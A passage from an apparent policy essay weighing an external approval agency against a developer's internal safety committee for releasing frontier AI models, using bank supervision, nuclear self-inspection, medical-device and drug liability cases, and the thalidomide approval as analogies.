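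Amodei takes bank supervision as the model for embedded evaluators, but bank supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the bank's problems but did not force it to fix them in time. Their presence also had not led the bank to keep a strong gatekeeper of its own, and it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

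Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. American plant operators founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), calls the regulator the "gorilla in the closet", whose existence made the industry listen to its own inspectors.

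A safety committee could benefit in the same way. If an agency were likely to block a flawed model, members who wanted to delay it could argue that waiting would spare the company a public refusal. The delay would also put the company at less of a disadvantage, because every rival would face the same agency.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much an approval protects the company from later lawsuits. American law treats medical devices and drugs differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits by injured patients. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a claim that the warnings were inadequate. A device maker therefore has less to fear than a drug company from a danger it discovers after approval. That makes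 Amodei's insistence on keeping liability one of the more important parts of his plan for anyone who wants the internal committee to stay alert.

In an emergency, an internal gatekeeper can act faster than an outside agency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the state, and an agency with a formal procedure could hardly have ordered a stop in that time. An agency would have more time to act before a launch. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that it might be Critical, so an agency would need to decide within weeks, with staff who already knew the model. Embedded evaluators could provide that familiarity.

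A slow agency can still protect people if products can't be sold without its approval. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. At the time a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. The agency never formally refused it. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that a new drug needed the agency's approval before it could be sold.

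Few people have the expertise to advise a government on AI or sit on a developer's board. Paul Christiano was advising the government's AI centre when he joined OpenAI's board. An agency that hires from developers, and whose staff hope to return to them, may come to share their view of what is normal. Politics is another risk. A president who dislikes AI rules could appoint officials who approve everything, and executives could then cite those approvals when arguing against their own committee. A president might also block a company he wanted to punish. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would help in court, but only months after the launch date.

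Legislators could reduce the committee's temptation to leave refusals to the state by requiring the committee to decide first. The agency would review a model only after the developer's committee had approved it in writing, and would receive any dissent along with the file. The committee would therefore have to decide without knowing the agency's view. If the agency then refused three of the next ten models the committee approved, outsiders would have evidence about the committee's judgment that its approvals alone could not provide.
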